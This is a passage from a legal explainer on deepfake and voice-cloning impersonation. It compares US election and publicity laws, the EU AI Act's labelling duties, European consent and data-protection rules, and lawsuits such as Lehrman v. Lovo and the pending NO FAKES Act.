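Maryland's election law took effect in June 2026 and is separate from the impersonation law that followed the Pikesville case. It prohibits knowingly or recklessly using a deepfake to spread materially false information for purposes such as influencing how someone votes. Prosecutors must also show actual or intended harm to a voter. The law does not define harm, but a call that tricks people into staying home is probably the clearest example. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

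Labels have a limited effect on people who see them. The Kansas Press Association article describes two experiments with 7,579 Americans in which warnings made people less likely to believe the claims in misleading AI images. But labels that only identified an image as AI-generated hardly changed people's willingness to share it. Labels can also make people doubt accurate information.

Many campaigns do not label adverts made with AI. By early September 2026, researchers had found at least 164 political adverts made or enhanced with AI, and about seven in ten carried no disclosure. The undisclosed adverts were not necessarily illegal, because the count includes harmless uses and adverts in states without a disclosure rule.

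### Why a judge struck down California's law

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, posted a mock campaign advert that used a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, then vice-president, to ridicule her. California soon enacted AB 2839, which prohibited the malicious distribution of "materially deceptive" election content, including fakes likely to damage a candidate's reputation or chances. Candidates, election officials and people who received the content could sue. Kohls challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

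The judge applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law, which courts use when a law restricts speech because of its content. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work. California's interest in fair elections was strong enough, but the law restricted too much speech. It covered fakes that hurt a candidate but not equally false ones that flattered them, which amounts to favoring one viewpoint over another. It also went beyond established categories of unlawful falsehood, such as defamation and fraud. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false.

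The law required parody to carry a label in text as large as any other on the screen, and on Kohls's video that label would have filled the whole picture. In a preliminary ruling in October 2024, the judge left one requirement in force, a spoken disclosure for audio-only content, because it was less burdensome. A rule like Louisiana's for telephone calls may therefore be easier to defend than one for video.

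Supporters of these laws argue, with good reason, that a defamation suit comes too late to protect an election. Kramer's calls went out on a Sunday evening before a Tuesday vote, and winning damages a year later would not change the result for a candidate.

Opponents answer that candidates can reply faster than courts can act, and that officials should not decide which political claims are true. Reporters were covering the New Hampshire calls by Monday morning, which supports the first point, although nobody knows how many recipients saw the correction. Disputes from 2026 support the second. A Texas candidate filed a criminal complaint after her opponent's adverts showed her at a football game in a shirt reading "taxes" instead of "Texas". *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports that his campaign called the video "obvious parody". *Colorado Hearing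 Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reports the dismissal of a state senator's complaint about a video of her as a grocery cashier.

The better approach is to prohibit lies about voting itself. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states could ban messages meant to mislead people about voting requirements and procedures. Such a law could cover Kramer's claim that voters needed to save their vote, whether or not he used AI. It would not cover a fake video of a candidate taking a bribe. The candidate would still have to rely on defamation law.

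### Canada's ban and its defence for parody

In June 2026, Canada amended its election law to ban creating or distributing an imitation of a political figure's voice or image that people are likely to mistake for the real person, if the maker or distributor intends to mislead. The ban protects candidates, party leaders and the chief electoral officer, among others (Riehl, 2026, *Canada bans “sophisticated deepfakes” of political figures*).

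Canada's old law applied to people who falsely claimed to be someone such as a candidate, but not to a person who altered a party leader's voice or image without making that claim. The new test depends on whether people would be deceived, so Kramer would have gained little there by arguing that his recording never named Biden.

The Canadian rule makes parody and satire a defence, whereas California required parodists to add a label. Kohls would probably have been safer under the Canadian rule, but a defence helps only after someone has been accused, and a cautious satirist may still decide not to publish. The Canadian constitution also gives legislators more room to limit speech, because it allows limits that a government can show to be reasonable and justified in a democratic society.

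### Why a phone call was easier to regulate than a video

Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, contrasted Kramer's calls with altered images of Donald Trump that a rival campaign had circulated. She disapproved of both, but said the New Hampshire case "involved a phone call—and that means this agency has a role."

An industry group that traces unlawful calls led the FCC to Lingo, Lingo identified Life, and Life's records led to Kramer. On 6 February the FCC also told other carriers that they could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if it did not deal with illegal calls within 48 hours, which is a more immediate threat to a telephone company than a fine. The agency still uses this power. The FCC (2026) announced that in September 2026 it had ordered American networks to block 14 companies that had broken its robocall rules.

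A person who posts a fake video doesn't have to display a verified number or send it through a company that must vouch for them. The FCC has no similar power to cut off a website, and federal law protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. If Kramer had posted the same recording on social media, he would not have broken the caller ID rules, and Lingo would have had no calls to vouch for.

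The telephone rules also have a gap, because carriers verify the number and not the voice. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) proposes stricter checks of customers' identities. These checks could make a caller like Kramer easier to find, but a consultant who gave his real name and used his own number could pass them and still play a cloned voice.

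## The European Union's duty to label deepfakes

The European Union regulates synthetic content itself, whereas American regulators penalised Steve Kramer for a false phone number rather than for the cloned voice. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI to mark the output so that software can recognise it, and requires professional users to disclose their deepfakes. An honest organisation can easily disclose a deepfake, but a fraudster who did so would ruin the fraud.

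### What the Act means by a "deep fake"

Article 3(60) of the AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people or things and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The definition does not mention consent, so content that an organisation makes with the cooperation of the person shown can still be a deepfake.

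Content can be a deepfake if it falsely appears to be either authentic or truthful. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), authenticity concerns how the content came about, including whether a real person took part, and truthfulness concerns whether what it shows is correct. A video of a synthetic executive reading out accurate sales figures is truthful but not authentic, so it needs a label. Reducing noise or removing a passer-by from the background usually does not create a deepfake. The guidelines also treat virtual reality as video for marking purposes. They do not bind the courts.

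### Who has to mark and who has to disclose

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. Most companies that supply such tools are providers. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional. Three duties in Article 50 matter for impersonation.

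| Duty | Who must comply | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose that a deepfake is artificial | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

All three duties now apply to both old and new systems. The AI Omnibus amendments, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed many rules on high-risk AI to December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Within Article 50, they delayed only the marking of output from existing systems. Deployers do not have to label deepfakes they made before 2 August.

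The amendments also banned AI systems designed to generate non-consensual intimate imagery. The transition period for that ban ended on 2 December, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. Marking the output does not make such a system lawful.

### Police work, satire and private use

The European Commission's *Article 50* exempts deepfakes from the disclosure duty where the law authorises their use to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. An investigator with legal authority to work undercover online could therefore use a synthetic face without a label. A police force that made a recruitment video with an avatar of its chief would still have to disclose that the avatar is artificial.

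Artists and satirists must also disclose deepfakes, but they can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) mentions end credits and exhibition notes as suitable places. Christopher Kohls, whose Kamala Harris parody would have been covered by California's label, would probably have found this rule easier to comply with. The lighter duty applies only if it is evident to the audience that the work is artistic or satirical, and content that is both creative and informative needs the ordinary label.

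People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no duty to disclose. The European Commission gives the example of individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and share them on social media. This is a large gap for victims at work. An employee who posts a fake recording of a manager out of spite could argue that the act was personal. The provider of the software would still have to mark the recording.

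### Two kinds of mark and a visible icon

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives providers and deployers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Providers who sign it commit to putting two kinds of machine-readable mark on most audio, images and video. One is metadata attached to the file, which identifies the content as artificial and is digitally signed so that tampering can be detected. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the sound or picture itself. Taking a screenshot, for example, removes the metadata, but the watermark may survive.

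Providers must also offer a way to detect their marks, normally for free. Each provider may use a different watermark, so someone checking a suspicious clip could have to try several detectors. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to introduce a solution that works across providers, according to DLA Piper.

Deployers who sign the Code commit to using an icon built around the letters "AI", or an equivalent label. Viewers must be able to notice it immediately, without clicking. For audio deepfakes, the label is normally a short spoken disclaimer at the start. According to the European Commission, 266 organisations had signed at least one part of the Code by 18 November 2026. They included OpenAI, Microsoft and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai, as well as public bodies such as the National Bank of Romania.

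### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. The EU's AI Office has a narrower role, which the Omnibus expanded. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions.

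The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A company with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €60 million, while a small company with a turnover of €20 million can be fined up to €600,000. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authority, but victims do not receive the fine, and the Act gives them no right to compensation. Claims under EU product liability law depend on separate rules.

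### A company with an avatar of its chief executive

A German manufacturer that makes a realistic avatar of its chief executive to congratulate staff on the year's results must label the video, even if the executive agreed to it and only employees will see it. The European Commission lists a nearly identical video as an example of a deepfake. The company is responsible for the labelling, not the employee who made the video.

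The company would not have to label the same message if it posted it as AI-written text on the staff intranet, because the duty for text covers only what is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This difference makes some sense, because employees know that others often draft an executive's written messages, but they expect a video to show the executive speaking.

Employees can tell from the label that the executive did not record the message, but not whether the executive approved it. A criminal can add the same icon as easily as the company can. If finance staff receive an urgent payment request through a labelled avatar, they still need to verify it through a separate channel. Such a request may seem more normal if the company regularly communicates through an avatar.

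If the avatar also answers employees' questions live, its provider must design it to disclose that they are talking to an AI system. The narrow exception for obvious cases can cover an internal assistant whose users have had training and know what it is, but a lifelike copy of the chief executive is less obvious.

### A ministry with a synthetic minister

A ministry might publish a synthetic video in which the minister explains a tax change in a language the minister does not speak. Public authorities count as deployers, so the ministry must label the video even if the minister approved every word. The label lets viewers know that the video is synthetic, and the ministry can cite it if an opponent accuses the ministry of deceiving the public.

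Other people may repost the video without the label. A platform that merely distributes someone else's deepfake is not a deployer, and the European Commission only encourages it to preserve labels. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks from their services, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. The ministry can protect itself better by putting the label inside the picture, so that removing it takes some editing.

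The threat of a fine may be weaker for the ministry than for the manufacturer, because each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. A parliament or a court may have more influence over a ministry that refuses to label its videos.

### A criminal who imitates either of them

A criminal gang that regularly earns money by cloning voices probably counts as a professional user, so it must legally disclose its deepfakes. Such a gang might imitate a chief executive to request a transfer, or a minister to ask business leaders for money, as fraudsters did with Guido Crosetto's voice in Italy. But a gang that already risks prison for fraud has little reason to fear an administrative fine. The authority would also have to find the gang before fining it, and the fine would not repay victims such as Massimo Moratti.

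The provider's duty is more promising because the software can add a mark without the criminal's cooperation. But nobody is likely to check for the mark with a detector during a phone call. The European Commission also accepts that providers may leave unrecorded real-time content unmarked if marking is not technically feasible and the people exposed to it know that it is artificial. Fraud victims do not know this, so a provider whose tool swaps faces on ordinary video calls should not be able to rely on that exemption.

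Even a mark that survives the call would not identify the caller. Under the guidelines, marking concerns how the content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. This rule protects privacy, since a watermark that named every user would also expose whistleblowers and satirists. Investigators still have to trace the impostor through accounts, payments and telephone records.

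Criminals can also choose software that adds no mark. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but a skilled user can alter the code or build a tool from components that the duty does not cover. The duty is therefore more likely to affect careless or inexperienced impostors. It could have affected a user like Dazhon Darien, who had paid for a subscription to a cloning website.

### Whether marking is worth the trouble

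Critics doubt that the technology is ready. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that no single marking technique meets all the Act's requirements and that no common benchmarks exist for testing one. She also expects uncertainty about where ordinary editing ends and a deepfake begins. Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”* (2026) argues that the Code answers several open questions sensibly but cannot overcome a structural shortcoming in the EU's approach.

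The definition of a deepfake is also so broad that a misleading product photo and a deepfake of a minister can carry the same two-letter icon. Technology companies had hoped that the Commission would narrow the definition, according to Reed Smith, but the final guidelines did not. People who see the icon constantly may stop noticing it, and some may assume that anything without it is genuine, which would help impostors.

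Supporters reply that marking helps people check content after they have seen it. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026), Karen Massin of Google presents the company's SynthID watermark as a way to learn how someone created or edited a file. She also names ElevenLabs, whose software produced the false Biden recording, among Google's partners on transparency.

If the cloning website in the Pikesville case had watermarked its output, and the watermark had survived the added background noise, a free detector could have supported Eric Eiswert's denial within minutes. A visible label would have been much less useful, because Darien would never have added one.

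A detector is useful mainly when it finds a mark. If it finds none, the clip may be genuine, or its maker may have used software that doesn't add one. A positive result can mislead too, because someone could pass a genuine recording through an AI tool to make it look synthetic. An employer should therefore treat the result as evidence and still ask where the file came from.

### Laws that depend on consent or harm

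Several European laws protect the person depicted in a deepfake more than Article 50 does, but they differ on whether disclosing that the content is fake helps the maker legally and on whether they cover private calls.

| Law | What it targets | Does a clear label help the maker? | Does it cover a fraudulent private call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Professional use of a deepfake without disclosure | Yes | Probably, if the caller acts professionally |
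| Danish proposal | Making a realistic imitation public without consent | No | Probably not |
| Italian offence | Spreading a deceptive fake that causes unjust harm | Probably, if it prevents deception | Uncertain |
| French offence | Sharing a fake of someone's image or words without consent | Yes | Probably |
| Data protection law | Using personal data without a legal basis | No | Yes |

#### Denmark's proposed right over imitations

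In July 2025 the Danish government published a draft amendment to the Copyright Act that would prohibit making realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. Everyone would have this right, and it would last until 50 years after their death. The draft allows satire, parody and social criticism, unless the imitation is misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or interests.

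The government planned for the amendment to take effect on 31 March 2026, and the final terms may differ from the draft. Under the draft, a person could seek removal of a deepfake and compensation, but its maker would not face prison for violating this right. Because the right does not depend on commercial use, it would have given Eiswert a stronger claim than Washington's right of publicity.

The ministry would need the minister's consent before publishing its video, even if the video were clearly labelled. The proposal would be less useful against fraud, because a cloned voice on a call to one finance manager is not available to the public, and a company tricked into paying is not the person imitated.

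#### Italy's criminal offence

Spreading some deepfakes has been a crime in Italy since 10 October 2025, when Law 132 of 2025 added Article 612-quater to the Penal Code. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant handed over, published or otherwise spread images, video or voices falsified or altered with AI. The fake must be able to deceive people about whether it is genuine, and spreading it must cause unjust harm to a person who did not consent. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

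The victim normally has to file a complaint. Prosecutors can act without one if the offence is connected to another crime that requires no complaint, if the victim is incapable because of age or illness, or if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions. A false video of a minister announcing a policy could meet this last condition.

The fraud that used Crosetto's voice took place months before the offence existed, so prosecutors cannot apply it to that case. If a similar call were made today, a defendant could argue that speaking live to one person does not "spread" a voice, although a recorded voice message would fit the wording better. Another difficulty is that the text links the harm to the person whose consent was missing, which describes Crosetto more easily than Moratti.

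Ordinary fraud law covers the lost money. Law 132 also allows a heavier sentence for other crimes when the offender's use of AI was especially insidious, made it harder for people to defend themselves or worsened the consequences. Prosecutors may find this provision more useful than the new offence when criminals clone a voice to steal money.

#### France's defence for labelled fakes

DLA Piper describes a French offence of sharing AI content that shows an identifiable person's image or words without their consent. The offence does not apply if the content is evidently artificial or the person sharing it expressly says so. The wording covers showing the fake to just one other person, so it suits private deception better than the Danish proposal does. But a labelled fake can still humiliate someone, and the victim would have to rely on other French laws, such as those on privacy or defamation.

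### Data protection claims over a face or voice

A person's face and voice are personal data when they identify that person, so the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually applies to a deepfake of someone living. Whoever decides why and how to make the deepfake needs a legal basis, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests. The manufacturer therefore needs a legal basis before it uses recordings of its chief executive to build the avatar, even if it labels the avatar as AI-generated.

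Consent can be a weak basis at work, because an employee may feel unable to refuse. A receptionist whose employer wants to clone her voice for its telephone system has less freedom to say no than a chief executive. Anyone who consents can also withdraw consent, and the employer must then stop any use that depended on it. A company that creates an avatar of an executive should agree with them in advance what will happen to it when they leave.

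The GDPR gives stronger protection to biometric data used to uniquely identify someone. A voice clone may not qualify, because it is made to imitate a person rather than identify them, but the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply. Those rules also cover some people who make deepfakes privately and are exempt under the AI Act, since the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing personal data on the open internet is not a purely household activity. An employee who posts a deepfake of a colleague may therefore violate the GDPR even if the AI Act does not require them to label it.

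An employee accused because of a recording can also use the GDPR against the employer. If a European school put a clip like the Pikesville one in a principal's personnel file, the principal could dispute its accuracy and ask the school to restrict its use while it verified the clip. The school could still investigate and keep a copy for a legal claim, but the principal would have grounds to object if it kept relying on an unverified clip.

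The person depicted can claim compensation for financial loss or distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice held that the claimant must prove actual damage, not just a violation, but that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Crosetto could claim against the people who cloned his voice. Moratti would have more difficulty because they misused Crosetto's data, not his.

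Romero-Moreno's *The enforced technical mandate* describes the legal response to deepfake fraud as fragmented. A data protection claim does not help a victim identify an anonymous maker, but the Court of Justice gave some victims another possible defendant in *Russmedia* (2025). An unknown person had posted an advert on a Romanian marketplace that used a woman's photos and phone number and falsely presented her as offering sexual services. The court held that the marketplace shared responsibility for the data and should have checked, before publishing such sensitive data, that the advertiser was the woman shown or had her explicit consent. A deepfake of a finance director discussing an invoice contains no comparably sensitive data, so the ruling may not require the same check.

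## Claims against makers of cloning tools and the platforms that carry fakes

A victim who cannot find the person behind a deepfake may still be able to find the company whose software produced it. Two voice actors sued such a company in *Lehrman v. Lovo*. They won a preliminary ruling in July 2025, but the company filed for bankruptcy ten months later and may have little left to pay them.

### How two actors' voices became a product

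Lovo, a company in Berkeley, California, sold subscriptions to software that reads text aloud in synthetic voices. Judge J. Paul Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the account of two actors, Linnea Sage and Paul Lehrman. In 2019 an anonymous user of Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, paid Sage $400 to record what the user called test scripts for radio adverts, which would stay inside the company. In 2020 another user paid Lehrman $1,200 and promised to use his recordings only for academic research. The actors say both users worked for Lovo.

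In July 2023, the two actors heard a podcast with a narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. They then discovered that Lovo was selling clones of their voices under the names "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". Lovo told the actors' lawyers that it had permission, that sales were negligible and that it had removed both voices. The actors say the voices stayed available.

Lovo asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling does not establish that Lovo did what the complaint alleges.

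| Claim | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited how Lovo could use the recordings |
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | A clone counts as a person's "voice", and Lovo used the clones to attract business |
| New York consumer protection law | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it did not have |
| Copyright in Sage's recording | Survived | Lovo played part of the recording itself to investors |
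| Copyright, for training AI on the recordings | Dismissed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, for the clones' speech | Dismissed | Copyright protects a recording, not the sound of a voice |
| Federal trademark law | Dismissed | The voices were the service the actors sold, not a sign of who supplied it |
| Fraud | Dismissed | The actors identified no out-of-pocket loss, and the contract claim already covered the broken promises |

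The copyright result follows from the statute, which allows anyone to make a new recording that imitates the sounds in an old one. On trademarks, Oetken worried that an established actor could sue a newcomer whose voice was naturally similar. Both limits protect human performers as well as software companies.

New York's Civil Rights Law was a better fit because it prohibits using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that the law did not cover digital replicas of living people because the legislature had added a section on replicas of dead people. Oetken disagreed because New York's highest court had already held that a computer-generated image of a living person could count as a portrait. He also held that Lovo could not avoid liability by giving the clones invented names. Under his reasoning, a Lovo subscriber that advertises with an unlicensed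 clone could also face a claim, even if it bought the voice in good faith.

The ruling is less helpful to someone like Eric Eiswert, the Maryland principal. He had no contract with the website that cloned his voice, and the website did not choose or advertise him as one of its voices, because a customer uploaded his speech. Lovo, by contrast, allegedly bought the recordings, made the clones and sold them itself.

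### What the actors can still recover

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog on AI lawsuits. Lovo again asked the court to dismiss the claim about training, calling it "conclusory, speculative", according to MLex's *Lovo moves to dismiss amended US infringement claims from voice actors* (2025). The court scheduled a hearing for 16 June 2026, but it did not take place.

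On 27 May 2026 Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee sells a company's assets and distributes the proceeds. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that the filing automatically stops lawsuits against the company and the collection of earlier judgments. Oetken paused the case the next day. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. The liabilities estimate is too small to include much for the lawsuit.

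The actors can still submit a claim to the bankruptcy court. They also hoped to represent every voice actor whose voice Lovo had used without permission. If 1,000 people shared all of Lovo's assets equally, each would receive about $245, before the costs of the bankruptcy. Even if Lehrman won completely, he might receive less than his original fee unless Lovo had insurance that covers these claims.

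### Why the right of publicity rarely helps an ordinary employee

New York's law is one version of the right of publicity, which varies by state but is typically used against people who exploit someone else's identity to sell something. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), an advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler after she refused to appear in a car commercial. A federal appeals court let Midler sue, but limited its ruling to the deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product.

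David Greene, a former host on the American broadcaster NPR, is suing Google, which he says copied his voice for NotebookLM, a tool that can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Google says it hired a professional actor. *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026) reports that a California judge refused to dismiss the suit in October 2026.

The singer Jason Isbell and other musicians accuse the music generator Suno of exploiting their identities, as Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* reports. They say users can type an artist's name and get songs that evoke that artist. A federal judge in Massachusetts has let the case continue, according to The Tokyo Ticker's newsletter *Your voice is not a genre* (2026).

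These plaintiffs all earn money from their voices. An accounts manager usually does not, which makes both liability and damages harder to establish. A fraudster who clones the manager's voice to request a transfer is not using it for advertising or trade, and neither is a colleague who uses it to fake a racist rant. Courts often base damages on what the defendant would have paid for a licence, but there is no market for an unknown manager's voice. New York also allows compensation for distress and extra damages for knowing misuse, but only if the use was commercial.

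An ordinary employee has a good claim when her employer exploits her voice. If a New York hotel cloned its receptionist's voice for a radio advert without written consent, she could sue even if she were not famous, but she would have to do so within one year. Officials face a further difficulty because these laws generally exempt news and matters of public interest, which include much of the use people make of a minister's face.

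### Tennessee's rule for cloning tools

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 is broader in two ways. Its definition of a voice includes simulations, so a defendant cannot argue that a clone is not the person's actual voice. It also covers anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without authorisation. Record companies can enforce the rights of artists under contract to them.

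The "primary purpose" test works well against a website that sells ready-made clones of named singers. It is much less likely to cover a general cloning service that also narrates audiobooks and restores the voices of people who lost them through illness. The company could show that most customers have permission to clone the voices they use, even if it never checks for that permission. The service that produced the false Biden recording would probably have this defence, as would the cloning website in the Pikesville case.

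### What the NO FAKES Act would give each person

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a federal bill, would give every individual the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. This right would not depend on fame or commercial use, so Eiswert would have it just as a film star would.

A living person could not sell this right outright, but an adult could license it for up to ten years in a signed agreement that includes a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. So an employer could not rely on a vague sentence in an employment contract to keep using a former executive's avatar indefinitely. After the person's death, the right would pass to the heirs for ten years, and they could renew it up to a maximum of 70 years if they kept using it publicly.

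Under the bill, a person could sue anyone who made an unauthorised replica of them available to the public. Outside the special rules for online services, the defendant would be liable only if they knew the replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Parents could sue on behalf of their children, and record companies could sue over replicas of artists who had signed exclusive contracts with them. Like the Danish proposal, the bill would not help a company that paid an impostor, and it probably would not cover a cloned voice on a private call.

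The bill sets minimum damages, so a successful plaintiff whose voice has no market value could still recover money. A successful plaintiff would receive either the amount in the table or the sum of their actual losses and the defendant's profits, whichever was greater.

| Defendant | Minimum damages for an unauthorised replica |
|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work |
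| Online service that tried in good faith to meet its duties | $25,000 per work |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 for each display or copy, up to $750,000 per work |

A losing defendant would normally pay the plaintiff's legal fees, which matters when the minimum award is $5,000. Courts could add punitive damages for wilful conduct. Labelling the replica as artificial would not be a defence, so a video could comply with the EU's AI Act and still violate this right.

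Fame would still matter if a synthetic face resembled a real person purely by coincidence. Its maker would be liable for distributing it only if the maker knew of the resemblance and the person had both public recognition and a commercially valuable likeness. An unknown nurse, unlike a famous actor, could not sue.

### Safe harbours for tools and platforms

Under the bill, tool providers would be liable only for products that are primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, have little other commercial purpose, or are marketed for that use. Other providers would have a safe harbour, which protects them from liability if they meet the bill's conditions. Those conditions do not include checking for consent, so a general cloning service could let customers copy any voice they uploaded without being liable under the bill for the replicas they then published.

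The bill would require platforms to remove a replica as soon as technologically and practically feasible after receiving a valid notice. It sets no fixed deadline, unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which allows 48 hours. Services built around users' uploads would also have to remove later copies that match the removed file's digital fingerprint, but they would not have to search for other deepfakes. A slightly altered copy might not match, and the victim would then have to send another notice.

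Victims of anonymous makers would gain the power to ask a court clerk, without first suing, for a subpoena requiring the platform to identify the person who posted the replica. The platform could disclose only what it knew, which might be little more than a temporary email address.

### The free speech objections

The bill exempts news, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, within limits. Critics doubt that platforms would apply these exemptions carefully. In Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026), Amy Bos of the technology industry group NetChoice says the bill gives platforms a "dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. Senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz, Eric Schmitt and Alex Padilla also raised concerns.

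The bill's text supports the critics on this point. A platform loses almost nothing by removing a parody, but it risks at least $25,000 if it keeps the parody up and a court finds it liable. The bill limits a platform's liability to actual damages if it reasonably believed that the material was not a digital replica. That limit does not mention a reasonable belief that a replica was satire, which is harder to judge. A satirist who wanted the video restored would need a notarized signature and would normally wait at least 14 days, by which time an election campaign could be over.

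Supporters can point to the bill's penalties for false notices. Anyone who knowingly sends one would owe at least $25,000, and a sender who failed to consider the exemptions in good faith would be treated as having known the notice was false. TikTok, YouTube and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA support the bill. Senator Chris Coons, its sponsor, calls it a "real compromise".

The committee approved the bill unanimously by voice vote on 18 June 2026, according to Donaldson (2026), a lawyer at Holland & Knight. Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel* reported that some senators had free speech concerns but expected to resolve them before a full Senate vote. The House version was still in committee in August (BillTrack50, 2026), and neither version had become law by early December. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026) describes this as the proposal's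 fourth appearance in about three years. The bill will have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

The ELVIS Act would remain in force, because the bill preserves state claims that existed on 2 January 2025. The bill could override newer state rights over replicas in films, songs and other expressive works, except those on sexual and election deepfakes.

### Section 230 and content from a company's own AI

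Until Congress acts, Section 230 is a platform's main defence against claims over what its users post. Law360's *Mealey's Class Actions* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit accusing Meta of contributing to violence in Myanmar through anti-Rohingya posts on Facebook, because the posts came from other people. The same reasoning would normally defeat a defamation claim against Instagram over the Pikesville clip.

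Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, but courts disagree about whether that exception includes a state right of publicity. In 2021, a federal appeals court let Karen Hepp, a Philadelphia television presenter, proceed with a right-of-publicity claim after her photo appeared in dating adverts on Facebook. The appeals court for California and neighbouring states had earlier limited the exception to federal intellectual property. The NO FAKES Act would avoid this dispute because, under its own terms, it would count as an intellectual property law.

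The defence is weaker when a company's own AI produces the content. The statute protects a service only from liability for information provided by others, and anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information counts as its provider. Ashley St. Clair, a writer, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images of her that she says its chatbot Grok made at users' request. Her lawyers argue that xAI itself created the images.

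Companies that make cloning tools can argue that the user decides what to create. Courts have protected neutral tools, and nobody would say that a word processor's maker wrote a libellous letter typed on it. A customer who uploads a manager's voice and types a false confession supplies both the identity and the words. But the cloning software, unlike a word processor, produces the sound that makes listeners believe the confession.

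The defence should therefore be weakest where the company chooses the voice. Lovo allegedly offered Kyle Snow as a stock voice, and Google selected the voice in NotebookLM, so neither could easily blame a user for the resemblance. A service that clones whatever its customers upload has a better argument, though still a doubtful one. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a 2023 hearing that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but such remarks do not bind any court.

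Suits over AI training raise a different problem, because the AI may never recognisably imitate the plaintiff. Book narrators and others have accused Google and Meta of using their voices to develop AI systems. By August 2026, both companies had asked judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

### The FTC's proposal on suppliers

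In February 2024, the FTC proposed extending its impersonation rule to cover suppliers and the impersonation of private individuals. The proposal would bar suppliers from providing goods or services if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use them for unlawful impersonation in commerce. The FTC has not adopted either change.

A developer who advertised a tool for imitating tax officials would clearly be at risk. Whether a general cloning service is at risk depends on what "reason to know" means. Every large provider knows that some of its customers are fraudsters. If that is enough, all of them violate the rule, however careful they are. If the FTC must show knowledge about a particular customer, a provider can reduce its risk by not looking at what customers do. The *Studco* ruling gives banks a similar incentive. The FTC could avoid both results by listing the checks it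 expects.

### A consent check compared with a call-back

Voice-cloning services could be required to check consent by having the person whose voice will be cloned read a random sentence aloud, which the software compares with the uploaded sample. A tick-box is much weaker because a fraudster can falsely claim to have consent. The product-testing organisation Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning services in 2025 and could easily clone a voice from public audio on four of them, including Lovo's.

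An employer can instead prevent payment fraud by calling the supposed requester on a known number. The following invented figures compare the two precautions:

- Impostors defraud 20,000 companies of $40 million a year, in 100 frauds of $400,000 each.
- One cloning service supplied the voice in 20 of these frauds. The other 80 involved different software or ordinary email.
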